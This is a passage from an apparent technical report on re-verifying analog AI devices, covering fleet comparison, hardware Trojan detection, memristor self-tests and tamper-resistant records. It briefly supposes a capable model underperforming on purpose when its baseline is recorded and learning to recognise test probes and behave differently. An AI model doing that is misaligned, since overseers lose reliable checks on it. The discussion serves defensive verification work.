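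A fault in the training set is different because it is present in every copy from the start. If the training taught a model to answer a dangerous question, all its siblings may answer it too, and their answers would agree. Comparing the model with devices from another wafer would not reveal the fault, so the verifier would need the required answers described earlier for language models. A comparison within a batch would also miss deliberate tampering with the whole batch.

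When the devices belong to different people, fleet consensus also requires the owners to share results or trust a central organisation to collect them. Sending short summaries instead of raw data, as COSMO does, would help, because owners could share their devices' answers to fixed probes without revealing what their users had asked.

### Comparing across batches and ages

A verifier who has several batches can compare devices either on the same date or at the same age. Comparing them on the same date cancels the effects of changes in their shared surroundings, as it did for the buses in winter, but makes a new device look abnormal in an old fleet. Comparing them at the same age, such as by checking a device's twelve-month results against older devices' twelve-month records, cancels normal ageing. However, any change in the test equipment or firmware since those records were made can look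 like a fault in the device.

Using both comparisons can narrow down the cause:

| Pattern in the results | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| One device differs from others of its batch and age | A fault in that device, or unusual use |
| One batch differs from other batches at the same age | A manufacturing fault, or a different design or layout |
| Batches of all ages change on the same date | New firmware, changed test equipment or changed surroundings |
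| All batches change in the same way as they age | Normal ageing, or a weakness in the design |

These are only likely explanations. A batch may differ because one customer bought all of it and uses it more heavily, in which case the wear would look like a manufacturing problem. Splitting each batch between several sites would make the two causes easier to distinguish.

Mixing designs makes the devices in a fleet more independent of each other. *Accuracy and Long Term Stability Assessment of Inductive Conductivity Cell Measurements* tests a sensor for Argo floats that measures conductivity by induction, without the electrodes of a Sea-Bird cell. A weakness in Sea-Bird's encapsulant would probably not affect it. For AI, the equivalent might be the same trained model on two kinds of analog memory. These devices would already differ more on the day they were programmed, so the tolerance between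 the groups would have to be wider. The comparison would then be better at detecting a large change in a whole group than a small one in a single device. COSMO would have to treat the designs separately, because it looks for a single centre, which does not work correctly for a fleet that falls into distinct groups.

### When few siblings survive

Owners retire devices as they fail, so the comparison becomes weakest when the remaining devices are oldest and most need checking. The next table shows how quickly the tolerance has to widen as the fleet shrinks. The calculation assumes that sound devices have normally distributed scores and that the verifier accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The verifier can estimate the spread of scores only from the other siblings, so the tolerance also has to allow for error in that estimate.

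| Number of other siblings | Tolerance on either side of their mean, in measured standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 15.6 |

The refusal rates of the noise-trained Phi-3 devices had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. If a verifier measured the same spread among three siblings, the tolerance would be about 12 points on either side of their mean. With two siblings it would be 39 points, so almost any device would pass.

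Records from when the fleet was larger can prevent much of this loss. If the verifier already knows the normal spread, three surviving siblings allow a tolerance of about 2.3 standard deviations instead of 5.0. The old spread may be too narrow for aged devices, though, so the records should cover several ages. The outputs of retired devices are also worth keeping, because a survivor can be compared with what those devices produced at the same age.

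The owners' rule for retiring devices can corrupt the reference. Suppose six of ten devices have drifted in the same way, and the owners always retire the one furthest from the median. They would remove the four sound devices one by one and leave the six drifted ones, which would agree almost perfectly. Before retiring an odd device, the owners should compare it with a stored twin or an early snapshot to find out whether that device or the rest of the fleet has changed.

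When three devices are left and one differs from the other two, that is evidence that it has changed only if the other two are unlikely to have changed together. When two are left, a difference between them doesn't show which one has changed. When only one is left, any check has to rely on stored records or on a property that its outputs must have at any age.

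## Hardware Trojans: looking for a tampered chip without a clean one

The buses and floats went wrong by accident, but a verifier also has to consider deliberate tampering. Chip security researchers have studied this problem for two decades, and they call a malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture a hardware Trojan. A Trojan might leak an encryption key or disable the chip. Many of the Trojans they study stay inactive until a rare event, so ordinary tests miss them. The US Department of Defense first discussed the threat publicly in 2005, according to the slides for *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022). Early detection methods compared a suspect chip with a golden chip, a physical chip known to be clean, but researchers later had to find methods that work without one.

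### Why golden chips are scarce

To be sure a chip is clean, a company would need its own trusted staff, design software and factory at every stage. Yasaei, Faezi and Al Faruque (2022), in *Golden Reference-Free Hardware Trojan Localization using Graph Convolutional Network*, call this infeasible. Most companies send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for others. Vakil, Behnia and colleagues (2020), in *LASCA*, point out that only one or a few foundries can make the most advanced chips, and the buyer may trust none of them. A small batch from a trusted foundry usually costs too much, and it would be a poor reference for chips made elsewhere because each foundry's process is different.

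A buyer can instead examine a few finished chips under an electron microscope. Puschner and colleagues had one team make small changes to the layouts of four chips and another look for differences between the layouts and images of the manufactured chips. According to the trade magazine Electronics For You, the second team found every change in the 90, 65 and 40 nanometre chips. The 28 nanometre chip was harder to check because a speck of dirt could obscure a whole row of cells (the chip's standard building blocks). There were 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. This kind of inspection generally destroys the chip, so it provides evidence about a batch but not about the chip that goes into service. Images of an analog AI device's circuit would probably not show the conductances that hold what it learned.

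Even a buyer who has a golden chip must allow for manufacturing variation. Vaikuntapu, Sahula and Bhargava (2022), in *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection*, distinguish variation between chips, which makes a whole chip faster or slower, from variation within a chip, which differs from place to place. A Trojan's effect on delay can be much smaller than either. In the technology that Vakil and colleagues simulated, one common type of gate (a basic logic circuit) delays a signal by 45 picoseconds. If a signal takes 600 picoseconds to travel a path through the golden chip, it takes 60 picoseconds longer in a clean chip that is 10% slower. The clean chip therefore looks more suspicious than a chip of normal speed with an extra gate on that path.

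### Comparing two paths in one chip

Self-referencing avoids this problem by comparing parts of the same chip that should behave alike. Vaikuntapu and colleagues start from a trusted design and identify the wires where they think a Trojan is most likely. For each wire, they choose a suspect path through it and a reference path that has the same types of gates but avoids the wire. They then compare the delays of the two paths.

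If the whole chip is slow, both delays increase together. On a graph of one delay against the other, clean chips of different speeds therefore lie on a straight line, αP_s − P_r + β = 0, where P_s is the delay of the suspect path and P_r that of the reference path. Simulations of the clean design give α and β. A Trojan on the suspect path slows only that path, which moves the chip away from the line by a distance

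d = |αP_s − P_r + β| / √(1 + α²)

For example, suppose both paths normally take 500 picoseconds, with α = 1 and β = 0. In a clean chip that is 10% slower, both take 550 picoseconds and d is still zero. An extra gate that adds 45 picoseconds to the suspect path raises d to about 32. This works even when the Trojan is inactive, because the gate still delays the signal.

Variation within the chip also moves clean chips off the line. The researchers reduce this effect by choosing paths that are close together, since neighbouring transistors tend to vary alike. They simulate many clean chips and set an alarm threshold that keeps the false alarm rate to 3% or less. Where the design has no suitable reference path, they add gates to create one, which increased the area of the circuits by up to 14.2%.

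All the tests were simulations, run on nine standard circuits of 84 to 659 gates, with 500 clean and 500 altered versions of each. Even with the least reliable pair of paths in each circuit, the method detected every altered version of eight circuits and 99% of the altered versions of the ninth. The false alarm rate was zero for six circuits and 3% for the other three. The smallest Trojan detected was a single gate.

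These rates apply to one pair of paths, but a chip fails if any of its pairs exceeds the threshold. One circuit had 27 pairs. If each had an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, 56% of clean chips would fail. The real figure should be lower, because 3% was the rate for the worst pair. The method could also miss a Trojan on a wire outside the pairs. They included every wire that the researchers considered a likely target, but only 3.8% to 55.5% of all wires, depending on the circuit.

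The method also fails if a change affects both paths equally. Vaikuntapu and colleagues consider this unlikely because an attacker would not know which pairs the verifier had chosen, and they put the chance of guessing a pair at no more than about 1 in 185,000. The verifier therefore has to keep the choice secret, even from the foundry.

### Predicting a chip from its design

LASCA, the method of Vakil and colleagues, uses a trusted design model in much the same way as a digital twin. Standard design software calculates how much time each signal has to spare before the chip's clock next ticks. Real chips differ from this prediction, partly because foundries keep improving a process after releasing their model of it. LASCA corrects the prediction as follows:

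1. A trusted laboratory sorts the finished chips into fast, normal and slow groups.
2. It raises the clock speed of each chip in small steps until a signal arrives too late, which shows how much time that signal had to spare.
3. It averages the measurements for each path over all the chips in a group.
4. A small neural network learns to predict the gap between the measured and calculated times from 48 features of each path, such as the number of gates and the length of wire.
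5. The laboratory adds the predicted gap to the calculated time. It flags a path if the measured average still differs by more than four standard deviations of the network's error.

Averaging over 100 chips makes the random variation ten times smaller. The paper says a hundred times, but the standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of chips. For the fast versions of an encryption circuit, the alarm threshold was about 30 picoseconds, less than the 45 picoseconds of delay that an extra gate would typically add.

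The researchers had no manufactured chips, so they simulated 100 for each speed group and tested three circuits of 6,000 to 114,000 gates. The method detected between 80.3% and 88.6% of the gates that Trojans had added to a path, and flagged between 0.11% and 0.39% of clean paths. The smallest change it could find was again one gate. It found fewer of the connections that a Trojan uses only to monitor a wire, because these delay the signal less. At a false alarm rate of 0.15%, a laboratory that tests 20,000 paths will still have about 30 clean paths to investigate.

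LASCA fits its correction to the suspect chips themselves, so its neural network could learn to treat a Trojan as normal. To test this, the researchers included up to 40 altered paths in training sets of at least 4,000. Detection hardly suffered, because the network learned how general features of a path affect its timing, and a few unusual paths had little effect on that. This supports the earlier suggestion that a refitted twin of a phase-change chip should adjust only a few general factors. However, the correction would probably still include a change that affected most paths in the same way.

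The averaging also relies on the foundry having put the same Trojan in every chip. If only one chip in 100 had an extra gate, the average delay would rise by 0.45 picoseconds, far too little to notice. LASCA is therefore suited to finding an altered batch, while self-referencing tests each chip separately and can find a single altered one.

### Newer methods and their limits

Both methods need the chip's design, which a customer who buys a ready-made processor does not have. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria et al., 2026) considers processors whose designer and foundry are both suspect. It uses language models, working from a published design with the same or similar instructions, to write test programs that trigger rare events inside a processor. On two other processors, the programs triggered more than 80% of the rarest 5% of events. This figure measures how thoroughly the programs exercise a processor,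 not how many Trojans they find. An analog AI model also has no equivalent of a processor's manual, which gives the correct result of each instruction.

Another approach needs neither the design nor a second chip. In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) recorded the electromagnetic emissions of a real programmable chip as it processed 1,000 inputs. They grouped similar recordings and treated the largest group as normal. Their main rule raises an alarm only if there is clear statistical evidence of more than one group and at least 20% of the recordings fall outside the largest. With four different Trojans, 21–50% of the recordings fell outside it, compared with none for the clean circuit. But they expect that a Trojan may be active in only 2–5% of recordings, which would be too few to raise the alarm.

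A Trojan that is always active would affect every recording, so there would be no normal recordings to compare against. In *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) fit a statistical model to the emissions over longer and shorter time windows, and treat it as a warning sign if the model's complexity changes unusually little between them. In that experiment, the Trojan reduced the model to about three components. In their later *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*, a Trojan based on the same public example kept the model close to its maximum of ten. Neither paper gives a detection or false alarm rate. Tahghigh and Salmani could recognise the effect because they had a clean version of the circuit. Without one, a verifier would not know how much stability is unusual.

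Other software looks for Trojans in the design before manufacture. *TROJAN-GUARD* (Thorat, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reports finding 92.3% of the Trojans in its test data. However, leading detectors of this general type failed to find the Trojans in the larger, more realistic test cases created in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025). High detection rates on small test circuits are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a commercial chip.

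### Trojans that every sibling shares

A foundry makes every chip in a batch with the same masks, the stencils that define a chip's layers. If someone alters the masks or the design they came from, every chip in the batch has the same change, called a common-mode change, so comparing more of the chips with each other will never reveal it.

*A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that can detect a Trojan even when both copies being compared contain it. The method applies to circuits whose answer to an input should not depend on earlier inputs. Software models two copies of the design, gives them the same input and allows their histories to differ in any way. If one history has activated the Trojan and the other has not, the copies behave differently. This comparison found 27 of the 28 Trojans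 in a public collection, and a check for parts of the design that it had not covered found the last one. The method examines only the design, so it cannot detect changes that the foundry makes later.

A verifier could try a weaker version of this test on an analog AI device with fixed weights. Apart from noise, the device should give the same output for a probe whatever inputs came before it. This requires no twin, sibling or old record. The test is weaker because the verifier can try only a limited number of input histories on a physical device, while the software covers them all.

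The table sets out whom and what each method has to trust.

| Method | Whom or what the verifier trusts |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a golden chip | Everyone who designed, made and stored that chip, and the test equipment |
| Comparison between sibling chips | The designer, the majority of the chips and the test equipment |
| Two paths in one chip, from Vaikuntapu and colleagues | The designer, the foundry's figures for normal variation and the test equipment |
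| LASCA, from Vakil and colleagues | The designer, the laboratory and its equipment, and most of the paths used to train the correction |
| Grouped recordings from one chip, from Tahghigh and Salmani | The test equipment and the majority of the chip's own recordings |
| Two modelled copies of a design, from Duque Antón and colleagues | The foundry and the software that checks the design |

Vaikuntapu and colleagues assume that the foundry may be malicious, but their method uses the same foundry's variation models to set the alarm threshold. If the foundry overstated the normal variation, the threshold would be too high. The researchers suggest that future versions could estimate the variation from monitors on each chip.

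### Three adversaries of an analog AI device

These studies all used digital circuits. Their measurement methods may not work on an altered analog model, because changing a conductance adds no gate and may not delay any signal. Their assumptions about trust apply more easily, and are a reason to consider three adversaries separately.

If an adversary alters one device, perhaps during a repair, all three substitutes for a golden reference remain intact as long as the verifier keeps them elsewhere. A baseline snapshot allows the tightest tolerance because it already includes the device's own programming errors, but the adversary may know which inputs it covers. The verifier can run new probes, chosen on the day of the check, on a twin or a group of siblings. An owner who has only a snapshot can record the device's answers to many more probes than the first check needs and keep the unused ones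 secret. A reserve of 10,000 would provide 500 fresh probes a year for 20 years, although a table that large could help a thief copy a small device.

**An adversary could alter the whole fleet** through the factory or a software update, and fleet consensus would then fail. The stored weights remain a good reference unless the adversary altered them before they were written to the devices. A snapshot made before the change also remains a good reference. If neither reference predates the change, the verifier has to rely on questions with required answers.

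Updates are difficult to check for tampering because a legitimate one may also change the outputs. If the devices have a digital twin, the verifier can apply the update to the twin to predict which outputs should change, then install it on one device and look for other differences. A device that learned in place may have no suitable twin, but its owner can still compare its outputs before and after the update and ask the developer to explain the differences. An update that only corrects for conductance drift should be easier to judge, since it should bring the outputs closer to the original ones.

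An adversary who alters the stored reference can make a sound device fail the check or, by altering the device as well, make a tampered one pass. This attack does not affect a direct comparison between sibling devices, because that comparison does not use the stored twin or snapshot. But if the verifier measures how far each device has moved since its first check, as suggested for a fleet with programming noise, the comparison also depends on stored records.

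| What the adversary alters | Digital twin | Sibling devices | Baseline snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device | Survives | Survive if most are sound | Survives if made before the change |
| The whole fleet, after the first records | Survives | Fail | Survives |
| The whole fleet, before the first records | Survives if the original weights are sound | Fail | Fails |
| The stored twin and snapshot | Fails | Survive if compared directly | Fails |

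### Signed records and separate custody

Signed hashes, like those used for digital models, would reveal a later edit to a stored twin or snapshot. They do not show that the record was correct when it was signed, and they do not protect against someone who has stolen the signing key. An adversary could also swap in an older record whose signature is still valid, so each record needs a date, a version number and the identity of the device.

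The owner should sign everything else that affects the result, including the probe set, the tolerance, the ageing model and the comparison software. Suppose a device's refusal rate has fallen by 10 percentage points and the tolerance is 5 points. An adversary could make the device pass by raising the tolerance to 12 points, without touching the device or its snapshot.

Separate custody means that different organisations control the device and the evidence used to judge it. LASCA uses a simple form of separate custody: the foundry may test whether the chips work, but a trusted facility looks for Trojans. For an analog AI device, the maker, the operator and an outside auditor could each hold a copy of the records. An adversary would then have to alter all three copies in the same way, because comparing the copies would reveal a change to only one. This assumes that the custodians of the other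 two do not share a computer system or an administrator who could alter both.

Giving every custodian a full digital twin would create more opportunities to steal the model. Most custodians could hold only the twin's hash, which is enough to detect an altered twin but not to reconstruct it. One or two organisations would still need to guard the complete file, because a hash cannot replace a deleted file.

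A valid signature and several matching copies also do not show that the device on the test bench is the one in the records. The device's own pattern of programming errors could help identify it. If the snapshot includes readings of individual cells, the verifier can check whether that pattern is still recognisable. Drift will blur the pattern over the years, but an adversary who swapped the device for a sibling would struggle to reproduce thousands of these errors.

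## Memristor networks tested with a stored output or with arithmetic alone

Long tests keep a device out of service, so engineers have looked for tests short enough to repeat often. Much of this work concerns memristors, memory cells that hold the resistance set by an electrical pulse, even without power. Phase-change cells are one kind. In *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection* (2023), Ahmed and Tahoori propose a test that needs one input and one pass through the network.

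### One input and two numbers

A network that sorts images into 1,000 classes produces 1,000 scores for each image, one per class. With ordinary photographs, the mean and spread of these scores vary from image to image and from network to network. Ahmed and Tahoori construct a special image for which a healthy network's scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

1. A computer starts with random noise or a stock photograph.
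2. It runs the image through the digital network and measures how far the mean and variance of the scores are from 0 and 1.
3. It changes the pixels slightly to reduce the gap, leaves the weights alone, and repeats the process many times.
4. Engineers store the finished image on the chip.
5. During service, the chip pauses its normal work, processes the image and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its scores.

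The test then calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a normal distribution compared with one that has mean 0 and variance 1, it is

D = −ln σ + (σ² + μ² − 1)/2

D is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and it grows as either moves away from those values. With μ = 0.3 and σ = 1.2, the logarithm contributes −0.182 and the other term 0.265, so D is about 0.083. The chip fails if D reaches a chosen threshold.

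The method needs only one stored image, which occupies about 12 kilobytes for a network that takes small CIFAR-10 images. The earlier methods in the paper's comparison used between 10 and 10,000 test images. Ahmed and Tahoori recommend the method for networks with about 20 classes or more, because a few scores give a poor estimate of the mean and spread.

### Complete coverage in simulation

Ahmed and Tahoori ran all the tests in simulation, on six image classifiers with 18 to 201 layers and two networks that label every pixel of an image, one of them for brain scans. For each type and severity of fault, they made 1,000 damaged copies of a network. Some copies had random errors in all their weights, some had a small share of their stored bits flipped, and some had a small share of their weights replaced with random values. Coverage is the percentage of damaged copies that fail the test.

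Every classifier with random errors in all its weights failed the test, which is the 100% coverage that the paper claims. With 0.02% of the bits flipped, coverage ranged from 98.6% to 99.9% across the six classifiers, and with 0.1% flipped it was 100% for all of them. Lowering the threshold from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷ raised coverage from 99.1–99.7% to 100%.

These thresholds are probably too strict for a real analog chip. If the mean stays at zero and σ changes by a small fraction e, D is approximately e². A threshold of 10⁻⁴ allows the spread to change by 1%, and 10⁻⁷ allows about 0.03%. The mildest proportional errors in the simulations had a noise scale of 0.01, presumably about 1% of each weight, and the test flagged every classifier that had them. In the phase-change chip that Büchel and colleagues modelled, even the largest weights were typically off by 8%, so a new, working chip would almost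 certainly fail the test.

Ahmed and Tahoori do not report a false alarm rate, and their only healthy network was the digital one, which has no hardware errors. The results show that the test can detect imperfections, but a verifier needs to know whether a chip's imperfections are acceptable. The simulated faults were also widespread. ResNet-18, the ImageNet classifier with the fewest layers, has 11.7 million 8-bit weights, so flipping 0.02% of the bits changes about 18,700 of them. The results do not show whether the test would detect a few dozen failed cells.

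*Few-Shot Testing* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2024), a later version of the method, uses an image that makes a healthy network's scores nearly equal and raises an alarm if their standard deviation exceeds a limit stored on the chip. For one classifier with a fixed level of noise, coverage fell from 99.9% to 1.8% when the limit was raised from 0.42 to 0.46 above the healthy value. A verifier who raised the limit slightly to avoid false alarms could lose almost all ability to detect this noise.

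For the same reason, coverage figures from different methods are hard to compare. *Built-In Functional Testing of Analog In-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Das and Kandasamy, 2022) reports an average coverage of 94% for a test that combines random and structured inputs. This test may be worse than one with 100% coverage, or it may have been evaluated on faults that were harder to detect, with a more realistic threshold.

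### Scores in the wrong order

The one-shot test would miss any fault that only rearranges the scores, because the mean and variance do not depend on their order. Suppose a healthy network gives the test image a score of 2.0 for "cat" and −1.0 for "fox", and a faulty one swaps the two scores. D is still zero, so the faulty network passes even if it now classifies every cat as a fox.

Random wear is unlikely to swap scores this neatly, but an attacker could, as could a software error that read the final columns in the wrong order. More generally, 1,000 scores can change in 1,000 independent ways, and small changes in 998 of those ways leave the mean and variance almost unchanged.

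The remedy is to store all 1,000 expected scores, which takes about 4 kilobytes. The verifier can then compare them one by one, which would reveal a swap immediately.

### Recording the expected scores from the chip

In the published test, the expected mean and variance come from the digital network, so the reference is a digital twin reduced to two numbers. A verifier could instead record the chip's own scores at first use, which would turn the reference into a baseline snapshot. If the first reading has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the formula becomes

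D = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − 1/2

Suppose programming noise gives a new chip μ₀ = 0.05 and σ₀ = 1.04. Its D is 0.0028 when compared with the digital network, which is 28 times the loosest threshold mentioned above, but zero when compared with its own first reading. If later checks use that first reading as the reference, their tolerance has to cover only read noise, temperature and normal ageing. Global drift compensation, which also uses an early reading, can remove much of the ageing.

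A device that learned in place has no digital network from which to calculate the special image, but the verifier can record the device's responses to ordinary images instead. This check would probably be less sensitive, because Ahmed and Tahoori found that the same noise changed the scores for their special image much more than those for ordinary photographs.

Faults present on the first day become part of a snapshot's baseline, and they can be serious in these chips. Ahmed and Tahoori cite earlier research in which as many as 10% of a crossbar's cells were stuck at one conductance, often because of manufacturing defects. In simulations for *NeuroSim V1.5* (2025), a program for evaluating such chips, stuck cells reduced accuracy more than drift or differences between cells did. Some of the most damaging faults may therefore already exist when someone makes the snapshot, though comparing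 the chip with the digital network could reveal them. A capable model might also perform badly on purpose when its owner records the baseline, to hide a later decline.

### A pass mark before the snapshot

The owner can reduce this risk by checking that the chip is good enough before recording anything. Saha, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing of Compute-in-Memory Based CNNs Using Probabilistic Test Acceptance Limits*, do this with labelled images, whose correct classes people already know. The chip classifies randomly chosen images one at a time. After t images, with a fraction p correct, the test calculates a range for the chip's true accuracy:

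p ± m · √(p(1 − p)/t)

The multiplier m controls how cautious the test is. If the whole range is above the pass mark, the chip passes, and if the whole range is below, it fails. Otherwise the test continues. For example, suppose the pass mark is 83.39%, m is 2.5 and a chip gets 90 of its first 100 images right. The range is 82.5% to 97.5%, which includes the pass mark, so the test continues. If the chip has 180 right after 200 images, the range narrows to 84.7% to 95.3% and the chip passes. Chips close to the pass mark need many more images than clearly good or bad ones.

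Saha and colleagues simulated 1,000 chips running Mobilenet, a small image classifier, with this pass mark and multiplier. The test used an average of 953 images per chip instead of the full 10,000. It passed four chips below the mark and rejected one above it. The researchers then put the images in a fixed order, chosen because its first few images had predicted the accuracy of 500 other simulated chips well. With that order and a suitable margin, the test used an average of 707 images and made no mistakes.

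The range formula assumes a single calculation, but the test repeats it after every image and stops at the first clear result. A poor chip therefore has many chances to pass by luck. The simulated error rates are a better guide than the nominal 98.8% confidence for m = 2.5, although they also depend on how many chips are close to the pass mark.

Labelled images serve as the reference here, so the test needs no twin, siblings or earlier record. The owner could repeat it throughout the chip's life with the same pass mark. But a chip could fall from 91% to 84% accuracy and still pass, or keep the same accuracy while making different mistakes. A snapshot would reveal either change, so the two checks work well together, provided the chip passes the acceptance test before the owner makes the snapshot.

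### Probes that miss the change

Small probe sets save time but can give the wrong result. Saha, Rasul and colleagues (2026) measured this for simulated analog chips that generate images, in *Adaptive Testing of Compute-in-Memory GANs Using Backpropagation-Guided Test Compaction*. Such a chip has no single correct output, so the test uses a separate digital classifier to score whether its images are recognisable and varied. The full test uses 10,000 random inputs. With a selected set of 1,000, up to 10.2% of all the chips tested passed when they should have failed.

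The researchers reduced this error by giving the full test to any chip whose short test put it near the pass mark. With one choice of margin around the pass mark, no more than 1.2% of chips then passed wrongly, and in typical conditions testing was still 3 to 7 times faster on average than the full test. A verifier could re-verify in the same way, with a short check every week and a long one whenever the short check's result is close to the limit.

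A small set of inputs can miss faults partly because a single input may not use every cell. A crossbar row at zero volts passes no current, whatever the conductance of its cells. Many networks set negative intermediate values to zero, so any one image leaves some rows at zero volts and cannot reveal faults in them. Faults confined to a small part of the network are also harder to detect. When Ahmed and Tahoori damaged only a random 10% of the layers in their 2024 simulations, coverage for one network and type of error fell to 88.8%.

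A test that catches 1,000 randomly simulated faults may still miss a harmful one that was not among them. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (2026) warns that a rare combination of small errors in memory cells can greatly reduce accuracy, even though errors of that size reduce it only modestly on average.

Using new probes at each check is more likely to find a rare fault than repeating the same ones. Suppose a fault affects one input in 2,000. A random set of 500 probes has a 22% chance of including an affected input, and if it doesn't include one, every later check with that set will also miss the fault. With 500 new probes at each of ten checks, the chance of finding the fault rises to 92%. The verifier can draw the new probes from a reserve with recorded answers, like the one suggested for detecting tampering.

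New probes matter even more for a device that continues to learn. If it learns during the checks, it may adapt to the probes and answer them well while its other answers get worse. A more capable device might learn to recognise the probes and treat them differently from ordinary requests. The verifier can switch off learning during the check, if the hardware allows it, and avoid giving the device feedback on its answers. Neither precaution helps if the same questions also appear in ordinary use, which is another reason to keep the reserve secret.

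### A baseline renewed at every check

Learning and recalibration are supposed to change a device's outputs, so its owner may want to renew the baseline from time to time, but doing so can hide a large loss.

Suppose a device loses 1% of its remaining ability between checks, the alarm sounds at a loss of 2%, and the owner replaces the baseline after every check. Each check shows a loss of 1%, so the alarm never sounds. After 50 checks, the device retains 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its original ability. If the owner had kept the first baseline, the measured loss would have been 1.99% at the second check and 2.97% at the third, which would have set off the alarm.

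If each check has a random measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.5%, the difference between consecutive checks will exceed 2% about four times in 50 for this device, compared with about 0.1 times in 50 for one that is not declining. But each alarm would look like an isolated mistake, because a repeat test would usually pass. The owner should count these alarms even when they seem false.

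The simplest protection is to keep every baseline. The owner can then compare each result with both the latest baseline and the first, using a separate limit for the total change. With a limit of 10% on the total loss, the device in the example would fail at the eleventh check. For a device that is supposed to learn, this limit should apply only to abilities it must keep, such as refusing dangerous requests, because its other answers may improve.

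### Checking whether the parts add up

Tsai, Ting and colleagues (2023), in *Built-in Self-Test and Built-in Self-Repair Strategies Without Golden Signature*, avoid the problems of stored records by testing the chip's arithmetic. Their method uses the distributive law, which means that multiplying a whole input by the weights should give the same result as multiplying two parts of it separately and adding the answers. If A = A′ + A″, then

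ΣAᵢWᵢ = ΣA′ᵢWᵢ + ΣA″ᵢWᵢ

In the simulated chip, each column multiplies 16 inputs, all whole numbers from 0 to 15, by weight bits of 0 or 1. The test writes random weights, chooses random inputs and splits the binary digits of each input at random between A′ and A″. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary and might split into 1001 and 0100, which are 9 and 4. The chip then processes A, A′ and A″ in turn, and the test adds the size of any mismatch to a running total. It repeats this 100 times with new weights and inputs.

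A little algebra shows what the total measures. Let R be a column's reading, and let ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ be the random errors in the three readings, each with standard deviation σ. The exact sums cancel, which leaves

R(A) − R(A′) − R(A″) = ε₁ − ε₂ − ε₃

The variances of independent errors add, so this difference has a standard deviation of √3 · σ. The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the average mismatch is

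√3 · σ · √(2/π) = σ√(6/π) ≈ 1.38σ

The total over 100 repetitions should therefore be about 138σ. The simulated totals are close to this when the noise is large enough. When σ equalled one step of the converter that digitises the column's current, the average total was 139.6, and at half a step it was 70.9. At a tenth of a step the total was zero, because the converter rounds to whole steps and such small errors almost never change the reading.

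Tsai and colleagues use the totals to find the noisiest columns. In their simulation, noise of up to 0.35 steps reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 77.7% to 17.7%. They shifted the converter's range by one step to stop it cutting off small negative errors, and used the least noisy columns for the most important binary digits of each weight. These changes brought accuracy to within one percentage point of the ideal. The test circuits took up less than 1% of the accelerator's area. The simulated noise was purely random, so the results do not cover stuck cells, which Tsai and colleagues leave to ordinary memory tests.

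### Drifted weights still add up

The distributive law is difficult to use for re-verification because it holds for any fixed weights, whether or not they are the right ones. In this example, the inputs are 6 and 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.5, and the inputs are split into two parts, (2, 3) and (4, 1). The table shows how various changes would affect the test if the converter did not round its readings.

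| State of the chip | Reading for the whole input | Sum of the readings for the parts | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 6.8 | 3.1 + 3.7 = 6.8 | 0 |
| Weights drift to 0.4 and 0.45 | 4.2 | 2.15 + 2.05 = 4.2 | 0 |
| All readings 10% too low | 6.12 | 2.79 + 3.33 = 6.12 | 0 |
| All readings 0.5 too high | 7.3 | 3.6 + 4.2 = 7.8 | 0.5 |
| Converter cannot read above 6 | 6.0 | 3.1 + 3.7 = 6.8 | 0.8 |

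The test can therefore detect noise, a constant offset and a nonlinear response, but not a change in the model. In a simulation in *VeRA+*, one month of drift reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 68% to 19%. Columns with the drifted weights would still obey the distributive law, as would a chip loaded with an entirely different network.

Rounding complicates this slightly, because the exact sums in the simulations of Tsai and colleagues are whole numbers, but drifted weights would give fractions. Even without noise, rounding three such readings would produce a mismatch of one step about a quarter of the time, so the total mismatch over 100 repetitions would be about 25 steps. This total can't be used to measure drift, because it would be about the same whether the cells had lost 10% or 50% of their conductance, and ordinary programming errors could produce it on the first day.

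The law also applies only to linear operations. A neural network has nonlinear steps between its layers, so the test needs readings from individual layers, and some physical networks have no suitable part to test. The metal plate used by Wright and colleagues is nearly linear and might pass a version of the test, but their laser system would fail even when working properly.

Tsai and colleagues run their test once, just after the chip is manufactured. Repeating it during service would overwrite the model with random weights. An owner who has the original file can reload the chip afterwards, but reloading adds new programming errors and restarts the drift, so the old snapshot no longer describes the device. If the device learned in place and has no digital copy, repeating the test would permanently erase the model.

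The derivation does not depend on random weights, however, so a verifier could keep the existing weights and vary only the inputs, although Tsai and colleagues did not try this. The verifier could then measure the device's current noise, which would help them decide how much of any difference from an old snapshot is only read noise.

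## Concussion testing: comparing a brain with its own earlier scores

Anyone who compares a device with an old snapshot has to decide how much of the difference is noise. Doctors face the same decision with athletes' brains, which nobody can copy or read out. A concussion is a brain injury, usually from a blow to the head, that can temporarily impair memory, attention and balance. Doctors diagnose it by examining the athlete, because no single test can confirm it. To aid diagnosis, many athletes take a computerised test of memory and reaction speed before the season. After a suspected injury, they retake it and the doctor compares the new scores with this baseline. If there is no baseline, the doctor can compare the scores with norms, the typical scores of healthy people like the athlete.

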